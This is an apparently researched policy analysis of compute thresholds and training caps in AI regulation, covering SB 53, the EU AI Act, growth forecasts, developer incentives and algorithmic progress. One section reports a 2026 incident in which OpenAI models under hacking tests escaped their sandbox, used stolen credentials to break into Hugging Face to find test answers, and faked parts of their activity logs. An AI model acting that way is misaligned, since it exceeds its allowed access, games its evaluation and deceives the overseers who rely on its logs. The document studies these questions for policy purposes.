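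The largest omission is the compute used for abandoned runs and for the experiments that precede a successful one. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $9 billion in 2025. If GPT-4.5's final run cost a little under $500 million, that was less than a tenth of the 2024 figure. Epoch therefore thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. A threshold that applies to one model's training gives almost no information about the total compute used to develop it.

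Abandoned training runs have some legal effect in California. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that abandoned such a run halfway would still qualify. A cap on training runs would likewise forbid a run above the limit whether or not the developer meant to release the model.

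### Headroom under different estimates

The next table shows how much headroom each threshold leaves under two estimates of the largest training run. The last column shows the headroom for a developer whose largest model used just under 10^26 FLOP. A value above 1 means the threshold is still above current use.

| Line | Largest run is 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | Largest run is 1.3 × 10^27 (possibly Mythos 5) | Developer just under 10^26 |
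|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's cap, 10^24 | 0.002 | 0.0008 | 0.01 |
| EU threshold and Anthropic's proposal, 10^25 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.1 |
| California's threshold, 10^26 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Aguirre's cap, 10^27 | 2 | 0.8 | 10 |

MIRI's cap and both 10^25 thresholds are below current use under any of these assumptions. California's threshold is below the compute used for the largest runs but above that used to train many good models. When Biden chose the same threshold in October 2023, it was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

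Whether Aguirre's cap is well above current use depends on the compute estimate and on what counts as training compute. The estimate for Grok 4 leaves out synthetic data, reward models and any teacher model, all of which his rule could include. If those uses doubled the total, xAI would already have reached the cap with a 2025 model. The cap leaves substantial room only for developers like the one in the last column, who get frontier results from much smaller runs.

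### The Hugging Face break-in and California's law

What the threshold in California's law covers has already mattered in one case. In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability with the usual safety filters off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, having inferred that the test answers might be stored there. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 AI agents took part, and agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

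SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of that office said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. McCandlish later blamed the reliance on the 10^26 FLOP line for leaving the incident unregulated. But the law requires a report only when an incident passes two separate tests, one for the model and one for the harm.

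The harm test was enough to exclude this case. A loss of control or the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody stole any weights here. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and nobody has reported anything close to that.

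The remaining category, deception, fits better, because the agents falsified logs that OpenAI could have used to monitor them. The statute covers deception only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED describes the exclusion as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that is open to dispute because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, a regulator would have to find the higher risk of catastrophe. The Office of Emergency Services explained its position to Mission Local in terms of the type of incident, not the size of the model, saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

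It is unknown whether the compute line would have excluded it as well, because OpenAI has not published the total training compute for the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one more capable model that it had not released. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests that GPT-5.6 could reach about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, well above the line, but this is the same guess that fits poorly with the perplexity data for GPT-5.5. McCandlish cannot see OpenAI's figures and so cannot know either.

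One remark at the August hearing seems to support him. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local takes her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. But those apply to incidents rather than companies, so she may have meant the compute threshold. If so, Epoch's estimates contradict her, because they put Grok 3 and Grok 4 above 10^26, and both were trained before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still included the question of which companies such rules should cover among the choices facing the state in November 2026.

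California's own response has focused on the definition of harm. In September 2026, Newsom ordered a review that would consider making more kinds of loss-of-control events reportable, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, was published on 18 November. It recommends expanding incident reporting and cutting the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also lists independent testing throughout training, power to shut down models in an emergency, and baseline standards for all AI companies, but not a lower compute threshold.

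The report does propose a different kind of compute cap. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin explains that the state could limit how much computing power a company devotes to having AI systems do AI research. This would cover some of the experiments that a limit on a single training run misses. None of these recommendations was law when Wiblin wrote, shortly before legislators were due back on 7 December.

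Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP would not by itself have required OpenAI to report the break-in, because the harm test would still have excluded it. A wider definition of harm might have required a report if the models were above 10^26 FLOP. If legislators widen the definition but keep the threshold at 10^26, the law will still not require a report of a similar attack by a model below the threshold. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are below it.

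## How soon growth reaches a fixed ceiling, and whether the ceiling survives

How soon training runs reach a ceiling depends on its headroom and on how fast the largest run grows. Call the largest run U, the ceiling K and the yearly growth factor g. After t years the largest run is U × g^t, which equals K when

t = ln(K/U) / ln(g), or years = ln(headroom) / ln(yearly growth factor)

| Largest run now | Cap | Headroom | Growth per year | Waiting time |
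|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^27 | 2 | 5x | 5 months |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^28 | 20 | 5x | 1.9 years |
| 10^26 | 10^27 | 10 | 5x | 1.4 years |
| 10^26 | 10^27 | 10 | 1.5x | 5.7 years |

If training compute grows fivefold a year, raising the cap tenfold delays the date when the largest run reaches it by 17 months, and doubling a cap of 10^27 FLOP delays it by about five months. A tenfold error in the estimate of current use also shifts the date by 17 months. Legislators choose the cap but can only guess at current use and the growth rate. Estimates of the largest run range from near 10^26 FLOP, on the most sceptical reading, to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, a difference that moves the date by 19 months. The growth rate matters even more, since tenfold headroom lasts 1.4 years at fivefold annual growth and 5.7 years at about 1.5-fold.

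Fivefold annual growth in the compute used for the largest training run fits the record only until early 2025. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 3 in February 2025, Epoch AI's estimates for the largest run rose from 2.1 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, almost exactly fivefold a year. If Mythos 5 took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, growth over the next sixteen months was about 2.2-fold a year, and it was slower if Mythos 5 took less.

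The formula also assumes a steady growth rate. If training compute grew fivefold for one more year and then 1.5-fold a year, it would take 4.4 years instead of 1.9 to rise from Grok 4's level to a cap of 10^28. The higher the cap, the more the timing depends on growth in years that nobody can forecast well.

### How many models will pass a line

The number of models above a trigger threshold matters more than the date the first one crosses it, because that number determines the regulator's workload. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number using Epoch's database of notable models. They started with total AI compute and projected that it would grow about 4.1x a year, an average of a 6.3x historical trend and a 3.4x forecast that gives the forecast three times as much weight. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models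 in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of training compute. The largest model's share varied a lot from year to year, so they let it range from 5% to 50% and ran the calculation 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

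| Models above | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10^28 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (0–8) |

The intervals leave out some uncertainty. Weighting the two growth rates equally would raise the 2028 median for 10^26 from 81 to 101. The database misses many smaller models, so the counts for a threshold far below the frontier are probably too low. Kumar and Manning report that their intervals contain every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they had fitted the model to data that include those years.

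Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar numbers with a different method. It projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and run length, then estimates how many models will come close to that size. Its median estimate is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24. The pessimistic scenario has about 10 and the optimistic one about 80. The median passes 200 by 2030. Even in the pessimistic scenario, where investment stalls, a model above 10^28 FLOP appears in 2029.

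The record since then is too patchy to grade either forecast well. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. That was already within Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of the year. The evidence is thinner for 10^26 FLOP, where Epoch listed only Grok 3 and, as a speculative estimate, Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 followed in July. A single revised estimate can change this count. Epoch first put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP using benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but later thought it had used only slightly less compute than Grok 4, which would put it above 10^26.

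In a reply to backslashN, Nesov says the Claude models from 2026 that could be above 10^26 FLOP are Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below it. Adding his guesses brings the tally to six or seven. That is below the forecast's lower bound of 12, but the tally excludes any models that Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta trained that year. The forecast for 10^27 is compatible with either view of Mythos 5, because its interval for 2026 is zero to five.

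Neither forecast accounts for any effect of the rules on what developers train or release. If fewer models cross the threshold than predicted, the threshold may have deterred developers, but it could equally be that chips were scarce or that smaller models were good enough.

### A line that moves with the leader

Because any fixed threshold eventually covers many models, Kumar and Manning also consider one set relative to the largest training run. For example, a regulator could identify the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35 over the whole period. Raising the cutoff to about a third of the largest run's compute would reduce the median to between 6 and 8.

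In the notation above, the line is K = r × U, so the headroom is always r, however fast U grows. With r = 0.1, the leader is always above the line. With r = 10, the line stays at ten times the leader's compute and rises with it. That cap would only stop a developer from making a run more than ten times as large as any before it. It could prevent a sudden jump, but compute could still grow fivefold a year indefinitely.

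A relative trigger keeps the regulator's workload steady. But if models become dangerous at some absolute level of compute, the trigger will rise past that level and stop covering new models that are just as dangerous as those it used to cover. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies keep secret. A trigger set at a tenth of the largest run would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP if Grok 4 holds the record, or 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP if the high estimate for Mythos 5 is right.

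### What could slow growth first

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Matching the growth of the roughly six years since ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years. If today's trend is the 4.6x a year in Epoch's median scenario, this slowdown would reduce it to 1.5x to 1.7x a year, so the last row of the waiting-time table is a serious possibility.

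Longer training runs have contributed to the growth in training compute, but they are likely to stop contributing early. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020. On current trends, they will reach about nine months around 2027, and runs longer than that make little economic sense, partly because better chips arrive in the meantime. Compute growth would then fall from 4.6x to about 3.3x a year unless developers added chips faster.

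The more a developer spends on chips and power, the longer they take to add. According to Epoch AI, a developer can rent up to a few thousand chips almost at once, but an investment of around $300 billion would require a new chip factory, which takes four to five years to build. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September 2026 that finding computing power was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress" and blamed a shortage of power and labour (Muppidi and Huang, in *Future in motion*). Tangermann, in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, summarises reporting that roughly half of the data centres due to open in the United States faced delay or cancellation in the spring of 2026.

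The companies' plans suggest growth between the two rates in the waiting-time table. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and plans to have 30 by 2030, an increase of about 1.7x a year. Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027. If computing per watt rose 1.4x a year (an assumption for illustration), OpenAI's total computing would grow about 2.4x a year and Anthropic's about 2.8x in 2027. At those rates, growth would use up tenfold headroom in two to three years.

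Total computing capacity is a poor predictor of the size of the largest training run over a year or two. GPT-4.5's final run used only a small part of OpenAI's research computing, so a company willing to give up experiments could make its next run several times larger without buying more chips. Epoch AI found that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 200 times Aguirre's cap, will likely be feasible by the end of the decade, even allowing for limits on power, chips and data. If this is right, physical shortages could delay runs above 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP but probably wouldn't prevent them.

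Money looks less restrictive than recent headlines suggest. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, a third of the previous quarter's rate, and that the company is paying more for scarce computing. Growth of 45% a quarter is still 4.4x a year. Anthropic could fund growth in training compute close to the old trend if revenue kept growing at that pace, prices held steady and it spent a constant share of revenue on its largest runs, though none of these conditions can be safely assumed.

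The remaining possibility is that larger runs stop being worth it. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) collected reports that leading companies were disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs, and noted that some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. It concluded that laws based on the size of pre-training runs might become less effective just as new methods took over. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 fitted that prediction. But OpenAI's loss curve improved steeply in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in compute (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*). Amodei said in April, "We don't see anything slowing down" (The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*). He had billions of dollars to raise and was talking about compute in general rather than the size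 of one run, but the OpenAI data make it hard to argue that pre-training has stopped yielding gains.

If returns did fade, the waiting-time formula would have no answer, because usage might never reach a high cap.

### Whether the line is still there

The wait also gives governments time to repeal the cap. If a cap had, for illustration, a one-in-five chance of repeal each year, it would have a 91% chance of still being in force after five months, 73% after 1.4 years and 28% after 5.7 years. Repeal may become more likely once the cap starts to cost companies money, in which case these percentages are too high.

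Executive Order 14110 is the clearest case of a threshold that was revoked at about the time models reached it. When President Biden signed the order in October 2023, no known model exceeded its threshold of 10^26 operations. The largest, GPT-4, used about a fifth of that, so if compute grew fivefold a year, a model should have reached the threshold in one year. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The following month, xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch estimates to be above the threshold.

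The order may nevertheless have applied to Grok 3 for a while. The order's duties began with training, and *Slowdown After 2028* dates Grok 3's pre-training, on about 100,000 H100 chips, to 2024. A cluster of that size runs at about 10^20 FLOP/s, which was the order's separate threshold for data centres. Developers therefore probably reached both thresholds while the order was in force, although the first public model above 10^26 FLOP came out only afterwards. The 10^26 figure might not have lasted under another president either, because Caputo explains that both thresholds were placeholders until the Secretary of Commerce set new ones.

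The closeness of the dates is little evidence of a causal link, because Trump would have taken office on the date set by the constitution whatever the size of xAI's run. In May 2025 his administration also withdrew the AI Diffusion rule, an export regulation with the same 10^26 threshold, but that resulted from the same change of government, so it is hardly independent evidence.

Competition played a more visible part in Anthropic's decision to drop a voluntary limit. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which depended on its models' capabilities rather than on compute. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped the pledge in February 2026, and that under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the worry that companies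 abandon limits when keeping them becomes burdensome. It doesn't show that Anthropic was about to reach the old limit, or that a law with penalties would have been abandoned too.

Anthropic did later delay a training run, nine months after giving up its pledge. In June it had written that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to strengthen security and alignment work. He called this a substantial concession, given that the leading American companies are only months apart, and said that he might extend the delay (Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*). The delay is small relative to the growth trend, because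 training compute that grows fivefold a year rises by only about 20% in six weeks.

A compute threshold can survive after it starts to matter. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is still in place, although GPT-4 had passed it before the AI Act became law and dozens of models have passed it since. California's 10^26 FLOP threshold has also survived the arrival of larger models. But both thresholds trigger duties to test and report, which companies have less reason to fight than a ban on their next model. No government has yet had to defend a cap against a developer that wanted to exceed it.

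### Who can move the line

A government can also keep a threshold but change its value. Under Article 51, the European Commission must keep the AI Act's criteria in step with the technology, and Kumar and Manning note that the EU can raise or lower the threshold. If 165 models do exceed it by the end of 2028, officials will have a practical reason to raise it.

California's arrangement is slower because only the legislature can change the law's definitions. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must review them every year from 2027 and can recommend changes. That is still more than the state's failed 2024 bill, SB 1047, offered. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, criticized the final draft of SB 1047 for having no updating mechanism apart from an adjustment for inflation. They expect any fixed threshold to become obsolete, but acknowledge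 that an agency free to change the number could make planning hard for companies or extend the law beyond its purpose. They recommend setting the dates and procedures for reviews in advance and stating the purpose of updates in the law, such as covering only the most advanced models in at least one domain.

Revising a trigger is mostly maintenance, but the power to revise a cap can determine whether there is a limit at all. If officials may raise the cap whenever the leading developer approaches it, they can turn a fixed cap into a relative one without saying so, and the headroom never runs out. Pachocki's perplexity limits address this by attaching a condition to each change. As Free Press Journal describes it, the condition for passing the first limit could be a better way of monitoring what models are thinking, and further limits would eventually follow. If the research failed, the limit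 would stay where it was, as long as the companies kept their word.

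## Whether developers change their plans before they reach the line

Developers build data centres years ahead, so a cap can influence them before any training run comes near it. If it may forbid the run that a data centre is meant for, the cost to the developer today is roughly

q × L / (1 + r)^T

where q is the probability that the cap will bind, L is the developer's loss if it does, r is the yearly discount rate and T is the number of years until then.

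In an example with invented numbers, the law caps training runs at 10^27 FLOP, and a developer is considering a data centre that would open in two years for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The developer sees a 50% chance that the cap will still be in force by then and, if it is, a 60% chance that it will still want the larger run, so q, the chance that the cap binds, is 30%. If the cap binds, the developer trains a smaller model, finds other work for the spare chips and ends up $2 billion worse off. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that expected loss is 0.3 × $2 billion / 1.21 today, or about $500 million. If the data centre would otherwise be worth $1 billion more than it costs, the developer still builds it. If that margin were only $300 million, the developer would drop the project two years before the planned run.

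| Assumptions | Chance the cap binds | Loss if it does | Years away | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30% | $2 billion | 2 | $0.5 billion |
| Spare chips have few other uses | 30% | $8 billion | 2 | $2 billion |
| Government will probably repeal the cap | 5% | $2 billion | 2 | $0.08 billion |
| Higher cap, reached later | 15% | $2 billion | 4 | $0.2 billion |

A project with a $1 billion margin goes ahead in every row except the second. So a lot depends on what else a developer can do with its chips, and at present it has many other uses for them. A company as short of computing power as Anthropic could easily use chips that a cap on single runs left idle, so it might give up the largest run and still build the data centre.

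Once the developer has built it, the money is spent, and raising or repealing the cap would save the developer up to $2 billion, which is a strong reason to lobby. If developers expect one another to build and then lobby, they have less reason to believe the cap will last, and the cap has less effect on their plans before they reach it.

Vague proposals are even harder to plan around. Pachocki gave neither a level nor a starting date for his first limit, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. In November, the Governor of California proposed a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input, but gave no number for the cap. A company cannot work out how much it would lose under either proposal. The Democrats' victories in the 2026 midterm elections may have made some federal limit more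 likely, though Trump still opposes broad restrictions. A cautious company might sign shorter leases or choose sites that suit both training and customer use, but it would also have ordinary business reasons to do so.

### Duties that start before the threshold

Some duties under trigger thresholds apply before a training run has used the specified amount of compute. Under the AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", according to the Commission's guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Providers can therefore anticipate that a model will meet the threshold.

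A run that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady speed over 100 days passes the EU threshold on day 50. But the developer knows the planned total when the run starts, so it should notify the Commission by day 14. The notification must give the compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the Act's other duties for general-purpose models apply from the start of pre-training. A developer therefore needs people and procedures in place before it trains. It can also use the notification to argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, which may be more attractive than making the model smaller.

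Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run for which it "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. Planning such a run is not enough. If the company also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The yearly review of the law's definitions must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them.

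Two earlier measures went further. A draft of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could vouch for its safety. Biden's executive order covered companies that showed an intent to develop a model above the order's compute threshold.

Duties like these can lead a company to hire compliance staff early, but they cost little compared with a large training run. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $330 million. Under the first section's model, a developer that cut this run to 10^26 FLOP would lose nearly $100 million, or 29% of the run's cost. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If compliance cost $2 million (an invented figure), cutting a run to the threshold would pay only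 for a developer whose preferred run was less than about 17% above it.

### What developers have done so far

No developer is publicly known to have shrunk a training run to stay below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The European threshold didn't hold back the leading companies, since dozens of models had passed it by about a year after the EU adopted the AI Act.

The 10^26 threshold's effect on developers' plans is harder to judge because many good models fall below it. Anthropic evidently tracks the threshold, given its remark to Mollick about Sonnet 3.7. Yet it supported SB 53 and now wants a federal threshold of 10^25, which would be strange if it had shrunk its models to avoid regulation. Shrinking them would also gain it little if even one model exceeded 10^26. SB 53 requires a safety framework from the developer, not for each model, so keeping the other models small would mainly let Anthropic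 avoid reporting on them. GPT-5's smaller training run has commercial explanations.

It would be very hard for outsiders to detect that a developer had trimmed a training run to stay below a threshold. If a developer planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and stopped at 9.9 × 10^25, the 10% cut would be far smaller than the usual error in outside estimates. Only internal documents would show the original plan. The developer could also move some compute into work that the rule may not count, such as generating synthetic data, which SB 53's definition doesn't mention. An unusual number of models just below a threshold would be a clue, but outsiders' compute figures aren't accurate enough to reveal such a cluster. CalMatters reports that California's expert panel wants developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, but that would not reveal a run's planned size.

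After Amodei called for federal legislation on 30 November, the brokerage Wedbush predicted no material near-term effect on Anthropic's computing needs, according to EconoTimes. A near-term forecast is weak evidence about plans for data centres due to open in 2028 or later, which an expected cap would affect more.

Lobbying is clearer evidence that companies look ahead. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists changes to the bill that addressed opponents' concerns. The changes raised the revenue test for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer, so opponents apparently worried about the law's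 future reach as well as its initial duties. The opponents named in the analysis are trade and business groups, including the Chamber of Progress. None of the listed changes altered the 10^26 threshold.

Published safety frameworks are weaker evidence, because the leading companies had them before the law required them. The California Legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, though it found the companies' reporting uneven. The law makes publication compulsory but, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) explains, lets companies design their own risk practices. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. In Europe, Meta refused to sign the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, but this does not show whether it changed the size of its models.

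Two companies changed their training plans in 2026 for reasons other than a compute threshold. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and work on its next Astra model after the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei said Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks did not follow an incident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers who had worked on making models more capable moved to compliance, safety and monitoring, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Some of that may be preparation for the law Amodei is asking for, but he gave safety as the reason for the delay, and smaller research projects continued.

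A company that slows down before a cap takes effect risks falling behind its rivals. Companies could remove that risk by agreeing to slow down together, but Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that US antitrust law might treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output. Unless the government gives them legal protection, companies may have to decide separately, which gives each more reason to wait for the cap before slowing down.

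### Rushing to train before a cap

An expected cap can also make developers train sooner if it applies only to runs that begin after a certain date. The developer in the example would pay up to $2 billion extra to start early and avoid the loss if the cap were certain to bind. The developer might pay high prices for chips or skip preparatory experiments and safety work. A cap announced long in advance could produce a burst of large, hurried runs just before it took effect.

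The supply of chips limits developers' ability to bring large training runs forward. At 40% utilisation, a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP would occupy nearly half a million H100s for six months. Only a company that already had a cluster of roughly that capacity could bring such a run forward, and it would have to take the chips from customers or other research.

The EU gave developers a mild incentive to release models early. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late for the extension, so the extra two years probably mattered little to it. This is weak evidence of what developers would do before a cap, because the Commission could not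 enforce the rules until August 2026 and a company has far less reason to hurry to avoid paperwork than to avoid a ban.

### A cap as a target

A cap could also lead developers to train larger models. A company content with a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP might go up to a cap of 10^27 because the law implies that a run of that size is acceptable, or because it expects its rivals to use the full allowance. The 10^26 threshold doesn't seem to have had this effect on Anthropic, since McCandlish says that some of its 2026 models used considerably less. But this is poor evidence about caps, because crossing that threshold triggers duties, and a run just below it has no special advantage over a smaller one. Under a cap, the largest permitted run could produce the best model anyone may legally train.

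Larsen and colleagues raise a further weakness of limits on other quantities. They argue that developers could game Pachocki's proposed perplexity limit, for example by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z occurred, so its perplexity could stay high enough to meet the limit despite its abilities. A cap on training compute rules out that trick, but it gives developers a strong reason to get more capability from each permitted FLOP.

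## How far AI can advance beneath a ceiling on training runs

A cap on training runs prevents developers from making progress by making the runs larger. They could still improve their algorithms and training data, do more post-training, let finished models compute for longer on each question, and run as many small experiments as their chips allow. How much a cap slows AI depends on how much progress they can make in these other ways. Published estimates of the yearly gain from better methods alone range from about 2x to 60x.

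### Better methods at a fixed size

Researchers often combine the size of a run and the quality of its methods into one figure, effective compute. This is the training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some starting date. If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year and every run stays at a cap K, then

effective compute after t years = K × a^t

A run at the cap therefore matches a run m times larger, trained with the old methods, after

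t = ln(m) / ln(a)

Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency improves 3x a year, then after about 2.1 years a run at the cap would do as well as a 10^27 FLOP run would have done at the start. At 6x a year, this would take about 1.3 years.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024), written mostly by researchers at Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate. It compared how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text and how much compute each had used. The compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months (95% interval of five to fourteen months), which is a nearly threefold reduction each year. At the high end of the estimates, Aaron Scher of MIRI argued in 2025 that "catch-up" progress might be as fast as 60x a year.

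| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Time to match a run 10x larger | Time to match a run 100x larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | Slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 3x | Close to their central estimate | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6x | Slightly above the fast end | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60x | Scher's catch-up figure | 7 months | 13 months |

The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which captures little of the effect of post-training, and their data end before developers learned to train models to reason. Epoch AI later estimated that reasoning methods let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold, which would multiply the gains from more efficient pre-training. If pre-training efficiency rose 3x a year for two years and a tenfold gain from reasoning methods came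 in the same period, the total gain would be 90x, or about 9.5x a year.

Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed for an ability falls after a larger model has shown it. Developers who follow know that the ability is possible, can often copy the leader's methods, and may be able to train on the larger model's output. So a rate of 60x a year, even if it is right, is a poor guide to how fast capped developers could reach abilities that no model has yet. It is more relevant if much larger models already exist when the cap takes effect, because smaller permitted models could then catch up with them quickly.

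How much a cap slows AI also depends on how fast training runs would have grown without it. If the compute used in training runs grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year and a hundredfold gain takes 1.7 years. Freezing the size of runs would increase that to 4.2 years. But if runs grow only 2.2x a year, as the high estimate for Mythos 5 implies, and efficiency grows 6x, a freeze would increase the time from 1.8 years to 2.6. A cap that binds everyone could therefore more than double the time needed to reach a given level of AI, or add less than ten months to it.

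A government could offset better training methods by lowering the cap. If training efficiency triples each year, keeping effective compute constant would mean cutting a cap of 10^26 FLOP to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Officials would need to know the rate of improvement. Epoch AI and its co-writers at Google DeepMind also doubt that periodic updates would be enough. They argue that updates would work if only pre-training algorithms were improving, but developers are also changing which stages of training they rely on.

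### Post-training and time to think

Post-training can improve a model far more per FLOP than pre-training. Epoch AI and its collaborators compare GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably made from GPT-4o by training it to reason and letting it think for longer before answering. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest tier of MATH, a set of competition problems. They judge that spending the small amount of extra compute on more pre-training instead would have made almost no difference.

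DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, when its reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps. This reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP that counts both stages, a developer could keep that ratio by using 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 1.7 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The model would get a sixth less pre-training compute than if the developer used the whole cap for pre-training, but it would probably reason much better.

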